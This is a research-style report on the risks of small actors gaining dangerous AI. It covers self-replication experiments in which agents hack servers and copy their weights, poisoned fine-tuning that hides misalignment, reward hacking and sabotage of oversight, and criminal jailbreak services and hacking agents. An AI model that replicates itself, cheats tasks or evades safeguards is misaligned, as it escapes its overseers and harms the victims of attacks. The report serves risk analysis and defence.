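The largest American developers have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic at first treated it as a reason for stronger safeguards, then as a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays releases.

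### Tests with open-weight models in 2026

Air and colleagues, from the research group Palisade, tested the whole process in May 2026. An agent had to break into a server, copy its own weights and software onto it, and start a working copy. The table shows the share of successful attempts, excluding those in which the model refused.

| Model | Type | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 33% |
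| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open-weight | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open-weight | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 6% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 0% |

The closed models could not access their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead, which made their task easier in one respect. The open-weight model with the best result runs on one A100 chip, which costs $1–2 an hour to rent.

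The copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the initial instruction. In repeated tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

The targets were much easier to attack than real ones. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, and login details were easier to find than on most real websites. The researchers also told the agent which server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers with enough AI chips.

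In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found a way around part of this obstacle. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Theirs used open-weight models to plan a separate attack on each machine, and ran those models on the computers it had already taken over. Machines with AI chips could run the models for copies on weaker machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports 15 seven-day experiments on an isolated network of 33 machines. The worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines and produced up to seven generations of copies. It also exploited three flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended. However, the researchers had deliberately made the network vulnerable, and ordinary measures such as installing updates and isolating infected machines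 would still block the worm's paths.

Anthropic's researchers have since asked whether a system could spread without any AI chips. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole self-replication process in simplified tests. The researchers had removed some security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 took over all eight devices on an isolated network and installed a model on them in four of five runs, and reached seven devices in the other.

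The model that GLM-5.2 installed had only 8 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 itself is far too large for household devices, and models small enough to run on them could not yet do the same work. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters can complete many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. They forecast that if small models kept improving at the usual rate, they would match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026.

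Such a system would be slow. The researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. The researchers estimate that two million such boxes, the size of one known criminal network, would have about as much computing power as 40 H100 chips. That is a modest amount, but no single company could switch the network off.

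The evidence for the separate steps is uneven:

| Step | What tests have shown |
|---|---|
| Obtain money | Only in separate tasks, as part of RepliBench's work on resources |
| Obtain computing power | Open-weight models broke into simple, undefended machines |
| Copy itself and start the copy | Open-weight models did this on one or two AI chips |
| Repeat the process | Three further machines in Palisade's test, up to seven generations in the worm experiments |
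| Persist while people try to remove it | Only in separate tasks |

A system that steals computing power may not need money, so the first gap may matter little. The last gap matters more because companies and governments would want to remove a self-spreading system, and these experiments do not show how long it would survive.

A misaligned closed model would have to steal its own weights from its developer before it could spread, but an agent built on an open-weight model can simply download them. In some of Palisade's runs, agents fetched weights from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it. If a dangerous system got loose, stopping it could be extremely hard. Even shutting down the global internet or using electromagnetic pulses might not be enough, according to a RAND report that Barnett cites.

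### What a small developer would fail to notice

A company without safety staff would mainly check whether its model does the job, and a misaligned model can pass that check. Models learn most of the task before the misalignment appears, so a developer who keeps training to gain the last few percent may see only an improvement. General tests may also miss the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes. The trained model scored as well as the original on a test of truthfulness and gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave some when the questions mentioned fishing or the sea.

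Even a developer who looks for misalignment could miss it by reading too few answers. If 1% of a model's answers are misaligned, someone who reads 50 of them has a 61% chance of seeing none. Questions that resemble the training data are more likely to reveal the problem, but the developer has to know which part of the data was bad. Subtle errors in the data are the hardest to find, and in some tests they do at least as much damage as obvious ones.

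Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for seeming to succeed, and a small team that measures only completed tasks would count cheating as progress. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, but they did find more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

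The ability to spread is even easier to overlook, because the downloaded model may have it before the company changes anything. Testing for it requires an isolated network and people who can build realistic targets. Zhou and Freeman published their results on GLM-5.2 four months after Z.ai released the model, and by then any company could have built an agent on it.

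## Could a small team train a dangerous model from scratch?

All the dangers described so far begin with a model that a large company trained and released. If companies stopped releasing their strongest models, a small actor would have to train its own, and none could train one close to the frontier today. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts this year's largest training runs at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 300 chips would take almost 80 years to complete one.

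However, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls every year, so a small actor could wait until its own compute is enough. How long that takes depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers have estimated at anywhere from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given ability. If a new method matches an older one with a tenth of the compute, the gain is 10-fold. Better training data also counts as algorithmic progress, and Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that it may account for most of the gain.

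The 3-fold figure covers only pre-training and comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the effects of later training. For each of 12 score levels on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher took the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model and drew a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. A weighted average of the lines gives a 57-fold fall, which Scher rounds to 60.

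Scher's method measures catch-up, which is how fast it becomes cheaper to repeat what another developer has already done. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because latecomers can train on a stronger model's answers and already know that the goal is achievable. Catch-up is the right measure for a small actor, since a large developer would almost certainly reach a dangerous level first.

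But the data behind it are thin. The lines for individual levels fall by 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. One critic objected that the early models included Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods and so made later models look better. Excluding those two lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. Newer models are also more likely to be tuned to the tests, and many use extra compute when they answer, which the method doesn't count. Scher expects 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

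Controlled experiments give much lower figures. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations helped little, and the combined gain from those they tested was less than 10-fold. The exception was the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM around 2017. Its advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Developers who trained larger Transformers each year would therefore have seemed to make algorithmic progress without inventing anything. The team estimates total algorithmic progress at about 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. That estimate extrapolates from tiny experiments to training runs many thousands of times larger.

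Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined published model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 and found a gain of 1.57-fold a year. At their largest scale, only 10¹⁹ FLOP, data improvements contributed 12-fold over the whole period and model improvements 3.7-fold. Because they used only public material, their figure is a fair guide to what anyone can copy. It is probably too low for larger models, and it leaves out distillation and other synthetic data.

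Another check comes from nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Byrnes (2026) notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that nanochat cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, and attributes about 6-fold of this 600-fold drop to cheaper hardware. The remaining 100-fold drop over seven years averages a little under 2-fold a year.

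The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. Pre-training with public methods has improved by perhaps 1.5-fold to 3-fold a year. Catching up with an existing model by every available means, including learning from its answers, has been several times faster. Ho's personal best guess for all training is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance of a rate between 2-fold and 50-fold.

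### A worked example

Suppose a model first becomes dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute. Nobody knows the real figure. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the growth of the largest training runs at about 3.5-fold a year, so they would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about a year. Suppose also that a small actor can train a model with 10²³ FLOP, which takes 64 chips about 45 days and costs about $70,000 at the rental prices used earlier.

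The gap is then 10,000-fold. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the gap closes log(10,000) / log(r) years after a large developer first trains such a model.

| Source of the rate | What it covers | Fall per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public designs and data, very small models | 1.57-fold | 20 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 8.4 |
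| Ho's article for Epoch AI | Personal best guess for all training | 10-fold | 4 |
| Scher | Expected rate of catch-up | 20-fold | 3.1 |
| Scher | Weighted average, 2023–2025 | 57-fold | 2.3 |

A small actor with more money would have a shorter wait. Three hundred chips running for a year would perform about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost roughly $2.6 million. The gap would then be about 260-fold, and would close in 5.1 years if it shrank 3-fold a year, 2.4 years at 10-fold and 1.4 years at 57-fold. Cheaper chips would shorten all these times somewhat.

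The main assumption is that progress continues at a steady rate for long enough. The training compute needed to reach a given capability level has not yet fallen 10,000-fold for any level in Scher's data. For the best-documented level, roughly that of GPT-4, the trend line fell 8.6-fold a year from March 2023 to July 2025, or about 150-fold in total. Progress may also slow if the easiest improvements come first. Some improvements, such as removing duplicated text from the training data, can only be made once.

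Progress could also speed up if AI systems take over AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether such research could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. It kept accelerating in 49% of simulations that drew their inputs from published estimates, although Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The largest source of uncertainty was again the rate at which efficiency improves. The model's baseline rate is about 2.5-fold a year, based on four pooled estimates and focused mainly on the cost of running models.

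The second assumption is that the improvements reach small actors. Some will, through published papers and released models. But much recent progress comes from data, and Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. A small actor could avoid part of that cost by distilling a stronger model. If the dangerous model stayed closed and its developer stopped others from collecting its answers, small actors would probably catch up more slowly than in Scher's figures, which include distilled models.

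The example also counts only the final training run. An inexperienced team would need compute for experiments and failed attempts, and would have to do the later stages of training. But a criminal group may need a model that is good at only one thing, which could take less compute than a general-purpose one.

Even at the fastest rate in the table, a small actor would have to wait more than two years to train a dangerous model from scratch. Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones within four to eight months. As long as large companies keep releasing weights at that pace, a small actor will get a dangerous model sooner by downloading it. Training from scratch would matter mainly if the releases stopped.

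### Does the advantage of large models shrink?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that models trained on a small, fixed budget will eventually perform almost as well as the best models, however fast the leading developers' spending grows.

Their argument starts from a scaling law for loss, or prediction error:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is training compute, adjusted for the quality of the methods. No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Each further reduction in loss therefore takes more compute than the last.

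They then compare a leading developer with someone who spends $1,000 on every training run. Each year, better chips give both of them 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better methods make that compute 2.8 times as effective, so the small spender's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year. The leader also increases its spending 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold.

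With these numbers, if each starts with $1,000, the leader's advantage in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then narrows to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year the leader is spending about $340 million on a training run, but both models are so close to the loss floor that the extra money reduces loss very little.

The arithmetic is sound, and the growth rate it uses now looks cautious. The paper assumes that the compute of the largest runs grows 5-fold a year, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates about 4-fold a year over the past decade, and slower growth makes the leader's advantage smaller.

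The weak step is inferring ability from loss. Models with slightly different losses can differ greatly in ability, because a model may have to learn a skill such as arithmetic to predict only a handful of words correctly. Small differences in accuracy per step also compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps in a row about 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time does so less than 1% of the time. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson make a similar calculation and find that the leader's advantage lasts longer when a task has more steps.

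They also assume that both models learn from the same fixed body of human text, and they say they are unsure what happens when that changes. By 2026 it has changed, because leading developers now get much of their models' improvement from reinforcement learning. A model trained this way learns from its own attempts and is no longer limited to predicting what people have written, so the floor of 1.7 is a poor guide to how good it can become.

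Recent frontier results do not appear to be levelling off. Tadepalli cites METR's measurements of the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At the newer rate, the best model can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as a model six months behind it can, and the difference in hours keeps growing even if the lag stays the same.

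The paper's data are also mixed. Commercial models at a fixed low price were catching up with the best ones, but the gap seemed constant or growing for open models of a fixed size, which are a better guide to what a small budget can train. The evidence for catching up is therefore stronger for models that are cheap to run than for models that are cheap to train.

Small models could still be dangerous, because a model that can help make a weapon doesn't lose that ability when a better one exists. The catch-up calculation shows that small actors could eventually train such a model, even if they never match the frontier.

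### What small and decentralised groups have trained

Groups with little hardware have tried to pool their chips over the internet. This is difficult because chips in a normal training run exchange huge amounts of data after every step, which ordinary connections cannot carry. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published attempt. Each participant trained a copy of the model for 30 steps at a time and then shared a summary of the changes, compressed more than 146-fold. Anyone could join, and a program tested whether each contribution improved the model. A cryptocurrency network rewarded the useful contributions.

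Clark reports in *ImportAI 449* that about 20 participants took part at a time, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips. That makes about 160 chips, which a single well-funded small actor could rent in one place without these complications.

The table compares Covenant-72B with two earlier models trained over the internet and with Llama 2, which Meta trained in its own data centres. The compute figures use the formula 6 × N × T. MMLU is an older test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%.

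| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 33% |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24% |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67% |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 66% |

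Consilience shows that a large training run alone doesn't guarantee a capable model. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called it the largest distributed pre-training run up to that time, but the version that Lidin and colleagues tested did no better than chance on MMLU. Nous Research described the run mainly as proof that the technique works.

Covenant-72B is an advance on both. It matched Llama 2 almost three years later, with a little over half the compute. But Llama 2 was not at the frontier even in 2023. Clark writes that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is rather old-fashioned now. The largest training runs of 2026 used about 600 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* put the gap for earlier projects at about 1,000 times.

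That gap is closing slowly. From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, the compute used in the largest training run over the internet grew about 8-fold in a little over a year, while frontier compute grew perhaps 5- or 6-fold. If such projects caught up, training spread over many sites could weaken monitoring that relies on finding large clusters, as Barnett points out.

For now, the best model that a small group has trained from scratch is far weaker than models it could download for free. Kimi K2.5, for example, was trained with newer methods and about 12 times more compute than Covenant-72B.

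### The case for a new method that needs little compute

All these calculations assume that future models will resemble today's. But Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence and thinks a different kind of AI will. In the scenario Byrnes describes, a small team finds the right method, and its system goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or months, using very little compute. Byrnes borrows an older phrase for this, "brain in a box in a basement".

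Byrnes gives two reasons in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* why such a method could develop so quickly. First, it would not depend on huge collections of training data, which take years and billions of dollars to assemble. Second, if training a system from scratch took little compute, a team could test new ideas far faster than language model developers can.

A third reason comes from Byrnes's estimate that, since the Transformer, improvements to the core learning method have made training less than 10 times more efficient, not counting gains from data and engineering. Byrnes, who admits to having no experience of training language models, takes this as weak evidence that researchers get close to the limit of an approach soon after they discover it. If so, the first team to find a better approach might need only a little more work to make it efficient.

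An obvious objection is that with so much money at stake, someone would have found such a method already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in profitable fields, but points out that it took a long time for anyone to put wheels on suitcases. Examples like this show that people can overlook a good idea for years, but they don't show that this particular method exists.

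A stronger reply is that most of the ability of existing systems has come from scale. The Transformer had only a modest advantage in small experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues conclude that researchers may fail to recognise an important method until they have tested it with a lot of compute. A small team could have the right idea and abandon it because it looked no better than the alternatives. This problem would not arise if the new method worked at small scale from the start, as Byrnes expects, but no known method for building general AI has done so.

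Large developers would also probably find the method first or adopt it quickly. They employ many of the people who could discover it and can run far more experiments. If a small team did find it first, the team would keep its lead only while the method stayed secret. Once the team published the method or let its results become known, a large developer could apply it with thousands of times more compute and would gain more from it.

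A small team is therefore unlikely to keep a lead for long, but even a brief lead might be dangerous if its system could do serious harm on its own. Wide adoption would create a different problem, because any group with a few chips could use the method once it was public.

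## What have criminals, individuals and small firms done so far?

In the cases published so far, criminals have mostly rented closed models, although they could download a strong open-weight model and remove its refusals. The few attacks in which investigators identified an open-weight model caused the same kinds of harm that hackers caused before they had AI.

### Services sold to criminals

*Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes a chatbot named Luciferus, which a seller calling himself "Optimus_Prime" advertised on the hacking forum Exploit in August 2026. He claimed that it used a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. The security firm Sophos couldn't verify this and thought, with low confidence, that the service was built on one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. The price was $35 to $75 a month in the forum advertisement and $22 to about $47 on the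 service's own website.

Sophos asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of someone else's computer. It supplied the source code with an explanation in Russian. Sophos did not run the code, so the test shows only that the service complies with such requests. The seller also offered private models trained on a buyer's own data. If that offer is genuine, a criminal group could pay for fine-tuning without knowing how to do it.

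Kriminal, a rival service, has an ordinary website that can be found through Google, and its paid plans cost between $12.99 and $99 a month. The security firm ThreatDown read the code that the website sends to visitors' browsers. Its *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that the code lists xAI's closed model Grok as the main source of answers, and that Kriminal adds an instruction to every request telling the model to ignore its restrictions. Kriminal told customers, however, that it was not a jailbreak of another company's model. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) brought the finding to a wider audience. Kriminal's website claimed 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, an average of only eight messages per user.

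Kriminal also offers Claude for long documents and uses two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, for specialised tasks. It does not run even these two privately, but reaches them through OpenRouter, a commercial service that forwards requests to companies that run the models. ThreatDown considers Kriminal hard to shut down because each supplier sees only its own part of the business. This is true of the companies that handle its web traffic and payments, but xAI is much better placed to notice Kriminal because it receives the requests themselves, including an instruction that names the service.

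Most of the market works in a similar way. ThreatDown (2026) sorts the products into jailbroken mainstream models, resold access to legitimate services, and scams that take the money and disappear. It calls models trained from scratch for crime "vanishingly rare". According to The Record, researchers at Cato Networks found in 2025 that new versions of WormGPT, an early criminal chatbot, were also adaptations of existing models, although they saw some evidence that criminals were recruiting AI experts to make custom ones. The security firm ReliaQuest concludes from forum discussions and its own investigations that most criminals find abusing an existing model far more realistic than building one.

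### Attacks that used open-weight models

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the most detailed public case. A Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai connected DeepSeek's model to Hermes Agent, an open-source program from Nous Research that lets a model use a computer. The hacker sent the agent instructions through the messaging app Telegram.

In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent first looked for servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and tried to exploit a published security flaw. The attack failed because the one vulnerable server it found had the wrong settings for the attack to work. The agent then compared ten other groups of products and chose n8n, a popular program for automating office work. It downloaded a published exploit, sampled about 100 of the 25,209 n8n systems a search engine listed in China, and found three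 running vulnerable versions. This attack also failed, because the exploit needed a public web form and the forms the agent found required a login.

Unit 42 considers these failures narrow. The agent had sampled only about 0.4% of the Chinese systems, so a longer search might have succeeded. All the confirmed harm came from attacks the hacker carried out by hand. He stole data from three organisations through a flaw in a Citrix product and ran commands on 11 other systems.

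CrowdStrike, another security firm, studied four hacking groups active between May and August 2026. They mostly used versions of Claude and some DeepSeek models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article. One group broke into at least 15 Argentine health care organisations and appears to have stolen passwords and medical records from at least one. It used two Claude models and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the harm can't be attributed to the open-weight model alone. A second group broke into government systems in Brazil and Colombia, mainly with Claude Opus 4.8. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that none of the groups used new exploits or previously unknown flaws. They used AI to attack many organisations quickly through weaknesses those organisations could have fixed.

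State hackers use the same open-weight models. VPNCentral's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025* reports that malware called LAMEHUG queried Alibaba's Qwen2.5 through Hugging Face for help exploring victims' computers and collecting documents. CrowdStrike links this use of Qwen to Fancy Bear, a Russian state group. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that groups affiliated with the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI. These groups are not small actors, but their attacks show what skilled people can gain from models that small actors can also get.

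### How much of the work criminals leave to AI

Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (June 2026) found that criminals mainly used AI to speed up routine tasks such as writing phishing messages, and were adopting fully autonomous hacking more slowly than expected. More ambitious cases soon became public. *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'* (Cawley, July 2026) reported on JADEPUFFER, a ransomware attack on cloud servers in which a language model did all the work. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for restoring them, but JADEPUFFER lost the data it had encrypted.

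In most cases a person still directs the AI. The security firm CloudSEK found an unprotected server belonging to an affiliate of Rhysida, a ransomware gang. According to IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026), the affiliate used an AI agent called OpenCode to explore targets, prepare tools and carry work over from one session to the next. He chose the targets and approved sensitive actions himself. He stole data from organisations in several countries. Most of what he tried failed, including a scan of hundreds of thousands of British web addresses. The attacks that worked relied on leaked passwords and one unpatched flaw in a data analysis program. OpenCode can run on open-weight or closed models, so its presence alone doesn't show which kind he used.

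Better-organised attackers need less human involvement. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), a study of AI logs that hackers had left exposed, describes Hephaestus, a set of tools that could break into a network and stay there without human action. Its makers divided the work among more than a dozen agents, each with a narrow task that looked harmless by itself. The attackers succeeded several times over a few months, mostly in Southeast Asia, and the models rarely refused.

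### Individuals and small firms

Cisco Talos also reported the clearest case of damage by an autonomous agent, which seems to have been the work of one person. A Spanish-speaking hacker set up an agent on the open-source framework OpenClaw, named it Alex and described it as a criminal hacker. It targeted small applications inside Telegram that handle cryptocurrency. When the first model objected, the hacker replaced it with an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. He then let the agent work through a list of targets by itself. It copied one application's database, which held records on more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets, and prepared a withdrawal. It also renamed a victim's Telegram bot to show that someone had hacked it.

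Talos describes the second model only as uncensored. It was probably an open-weight model with its refusals removed, since Hugging Face offers thousands of models with labels such as "uncensored" (Alger, 2026). But Kriminal is also marketed as uncensored and runs mainly on Grok, so the description alone doesn't establish that the second model was open-weight.

Other people in the logs had much less success. One, who barely understood programming, got an AI tool to write software for flooding websites with traffic. He already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs. The model started to object once his purpose became clear, but by then it had supplied the basic software. A Chinese-speaking operator told an AI assistant that he was taking part in a hacking competition and used it to find recordings from real surveillance cameras, some almost a day long. The assistant carried out more than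 4,200 actions for him across two sessions, but its attempt to take over a server failed.

Talos concludes that what AI adds depends largely on the user's skill. Novices got tools that worked poorly and that they could not improve, while experts built systems that surprised the researchers. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, an analyst at the security firm GuidePoint says that much of the AI-written malware in real attacks is not very good. The analyst was speaking just after GLM-5.2 came out in June, when Russian-speaking hackers were already discussing how easily they could jailbreak it.

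The worst harm linked to individuals is terrorism. *Guardrails Under Test*, an August 2026 article about the work of the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, counts more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI was used as an assistant. They involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The article does not separate open-weight models from closed ones, and the death count doesn't show how many of those people would have died without AI. A terrorist who asks a chatbot for advice is also using a model as it is, without building anything.

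Small firms rarely appear in this research, partly because security companies look for criminals. If a startup's agent deleted a customer's files, the customer might complain or sue, but a firm that studies hacking groups would have little reason to investigate. The nearest example in the Talos logs is a bulk mailer whom the researchers link to a software company. He used AI to build a system that tested old email addresses, from lists of tens of millions of records, by sending real messages to them. The AI first called the plan "phishing-adjacent", but stopped objecting when he said the addresses belonged to former users of his website. He may have sent a lot of unwanted email, but he directed the project throughout and did not need an open-weight model.

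### Why open-weight models are hard to see in the record

Companies that run closed models can study how customers use them. OpenAI, for example, told Unit 42 it had already closed an account it believed belonged to the hacker in Zhuhai. But each company sees only its own service, as Anthropic acknowledged in its report on an AI-run espionage campaign. Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) says its cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse.

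Nobody is in a similar position to watch a model that a criminal runs privately. Investigators may not be able to identify the model even after studying the attack in detail. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu) describes a ransomware attack on British schools in September 2026. When a command failed, the attacker sent a new version 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the change was small or a complete rewrite, which suggests that a model was writing the commands. But researchers at the security firm Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's machine, so they couldn't tell which model it was, whether it ran locally, or whether a person was copying its answers by hand.

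This can greatly distort the published record. Suppose criminals used private open-weight models in half of all AI-assisted attacks, and investigators identified the model in 30% of attacks with closed models but only 5% of those with private ones. Private models would then account for one in seven published cases.

Evidence from unprotected servers gives a fairer picture, because an attacker can leave a server open whichever model they use. CrowdStrike found all four of its groups through such servers, and they still used Claude more than DeepSeek. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in the Talos study also used mostly closed models. This evidence is weaker because Talos gathered many of its logs from tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which normally run closed models. Both samples also over-represent careless attackers, and someone who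 takes the trouble to run a model privately may be more careful to secure their servers.

Criminals probably do prefer closed models, at least for now. Closed models are more capable, and Talos found that hackers could often get past their safeguards by claiming to have permission. Running Kimi K3 privately takes about two servers of expensive chips. Even the hacker in Zhuhai used DeepSeek through the company's own service, where DeepSeek could have seen his requests. Unit 42 thinks he settled on DeepSeek because American companies' safeguards hindered him. If so, stricter safeguards on closed models would push more criminals toward open-weight ones, where their activity is harder to see.

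### Whether a small actor has built a catastrophically dangerous system

Nobody has publicly shown that a small actor has built a system that meets Barnett's definition of catastrophically dangerous. The known cases involve stolen data, extortion, fraud and help with terrorist attacks. Together they have done serious harm, but no small actor's system is known to have caused a catastrophe or substantially helped to develop something that could.

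Reporting bias affects this conclusion less than it affects the share of open-weight models, because severe harm is hard to miss. Governments and journalists would notice an epidemic or a long power cut and look for the cause, whichever model the attacker had used. They might take a long time to find out that AI was involved, and might never learn which model it was.

However, a lack of visible harm is weak evidence about systems that nobody has used yet. A model could help a group develop a biological weapon with no noticeable effect until the weapon is ready. Past crimes also can't show whether someone could modify a released model to cause catastrophic harm, which would be enough for it to meet Barnett's definition.

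The published cases also involve weaker models than those now available. The groups CrowdStrike described almost always used older models, and WIRED reported their attacks two to five months after they happened. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro have been public only since November 2026, so if criminals are already using it, the first reports may not appear until 2027.

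## Do fewer chips and a delay of months keep small actors from doing great harm?

Some researchers expect small actors to stay behind large developers even with newer open-weight models, because large developers reach each new ability first and have far more chips to use it with. These advantages matter a great deal for harms such as mass surveillance, but much less for harms such as an attack with a known pathogen.

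### Why large developers reach dangerous abilities first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why cheaper training doesn't by itself let small actors catch up. They write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a. Training a program to label images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

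Every such improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that developers, including the largest, get a better model for the same budget.

Suppose again that a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. The largest training run uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a small actor's run uses 10²³. If methods become ten times as efficient, the small actor's run is equivalent to 10²⁴ FLOP with today's methods, still a thousandth of the dangerous level. The largest run is equivalent to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which exceeds that level.

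In practice the lead can be even larger. Pilz and colleagues point out that leading developers have increased their spending much faster than others, attract many of the best researchers and increasingly keep their methods secret.

Followers can still catch up when extra ability stops being useful for a task, as happened long ago with programs that read handwritten digits. Some dangerous abilities may also appear first in small, specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute for GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could be important in developing biological weapons.

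The basic model also assumes that everyone trains their own models. Small actors can instead use released weights without waiting for training to get cheaper, which is why the lag is now a matter of months. The first developer to build a model with a dangerous ability is also not always the first to notice that ability. Without thorough testing, some abilities may become apparent only after the model is widely available.

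### A million chips against 64

Compute also limits how many copies of a model its owner can run. Suppose a large developer has a million chips and a small actor has the 64 from the earlier training example, a ratio of about 15,600 to 1. One copy of Kimi K3 needs roughly 16 H200s, so the small actor could run four copies and the large developer 62,500. Each copy can answer many requests at once. If each could serve 100 agents, the small actor would have 400 agents and the large developer 6.25 million.

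Large developers need most of their chips to serve customers and train models. But if a developer with a million chips gave 1% of them to a single project, that project would still have about 156 times as many chips as the small actor.

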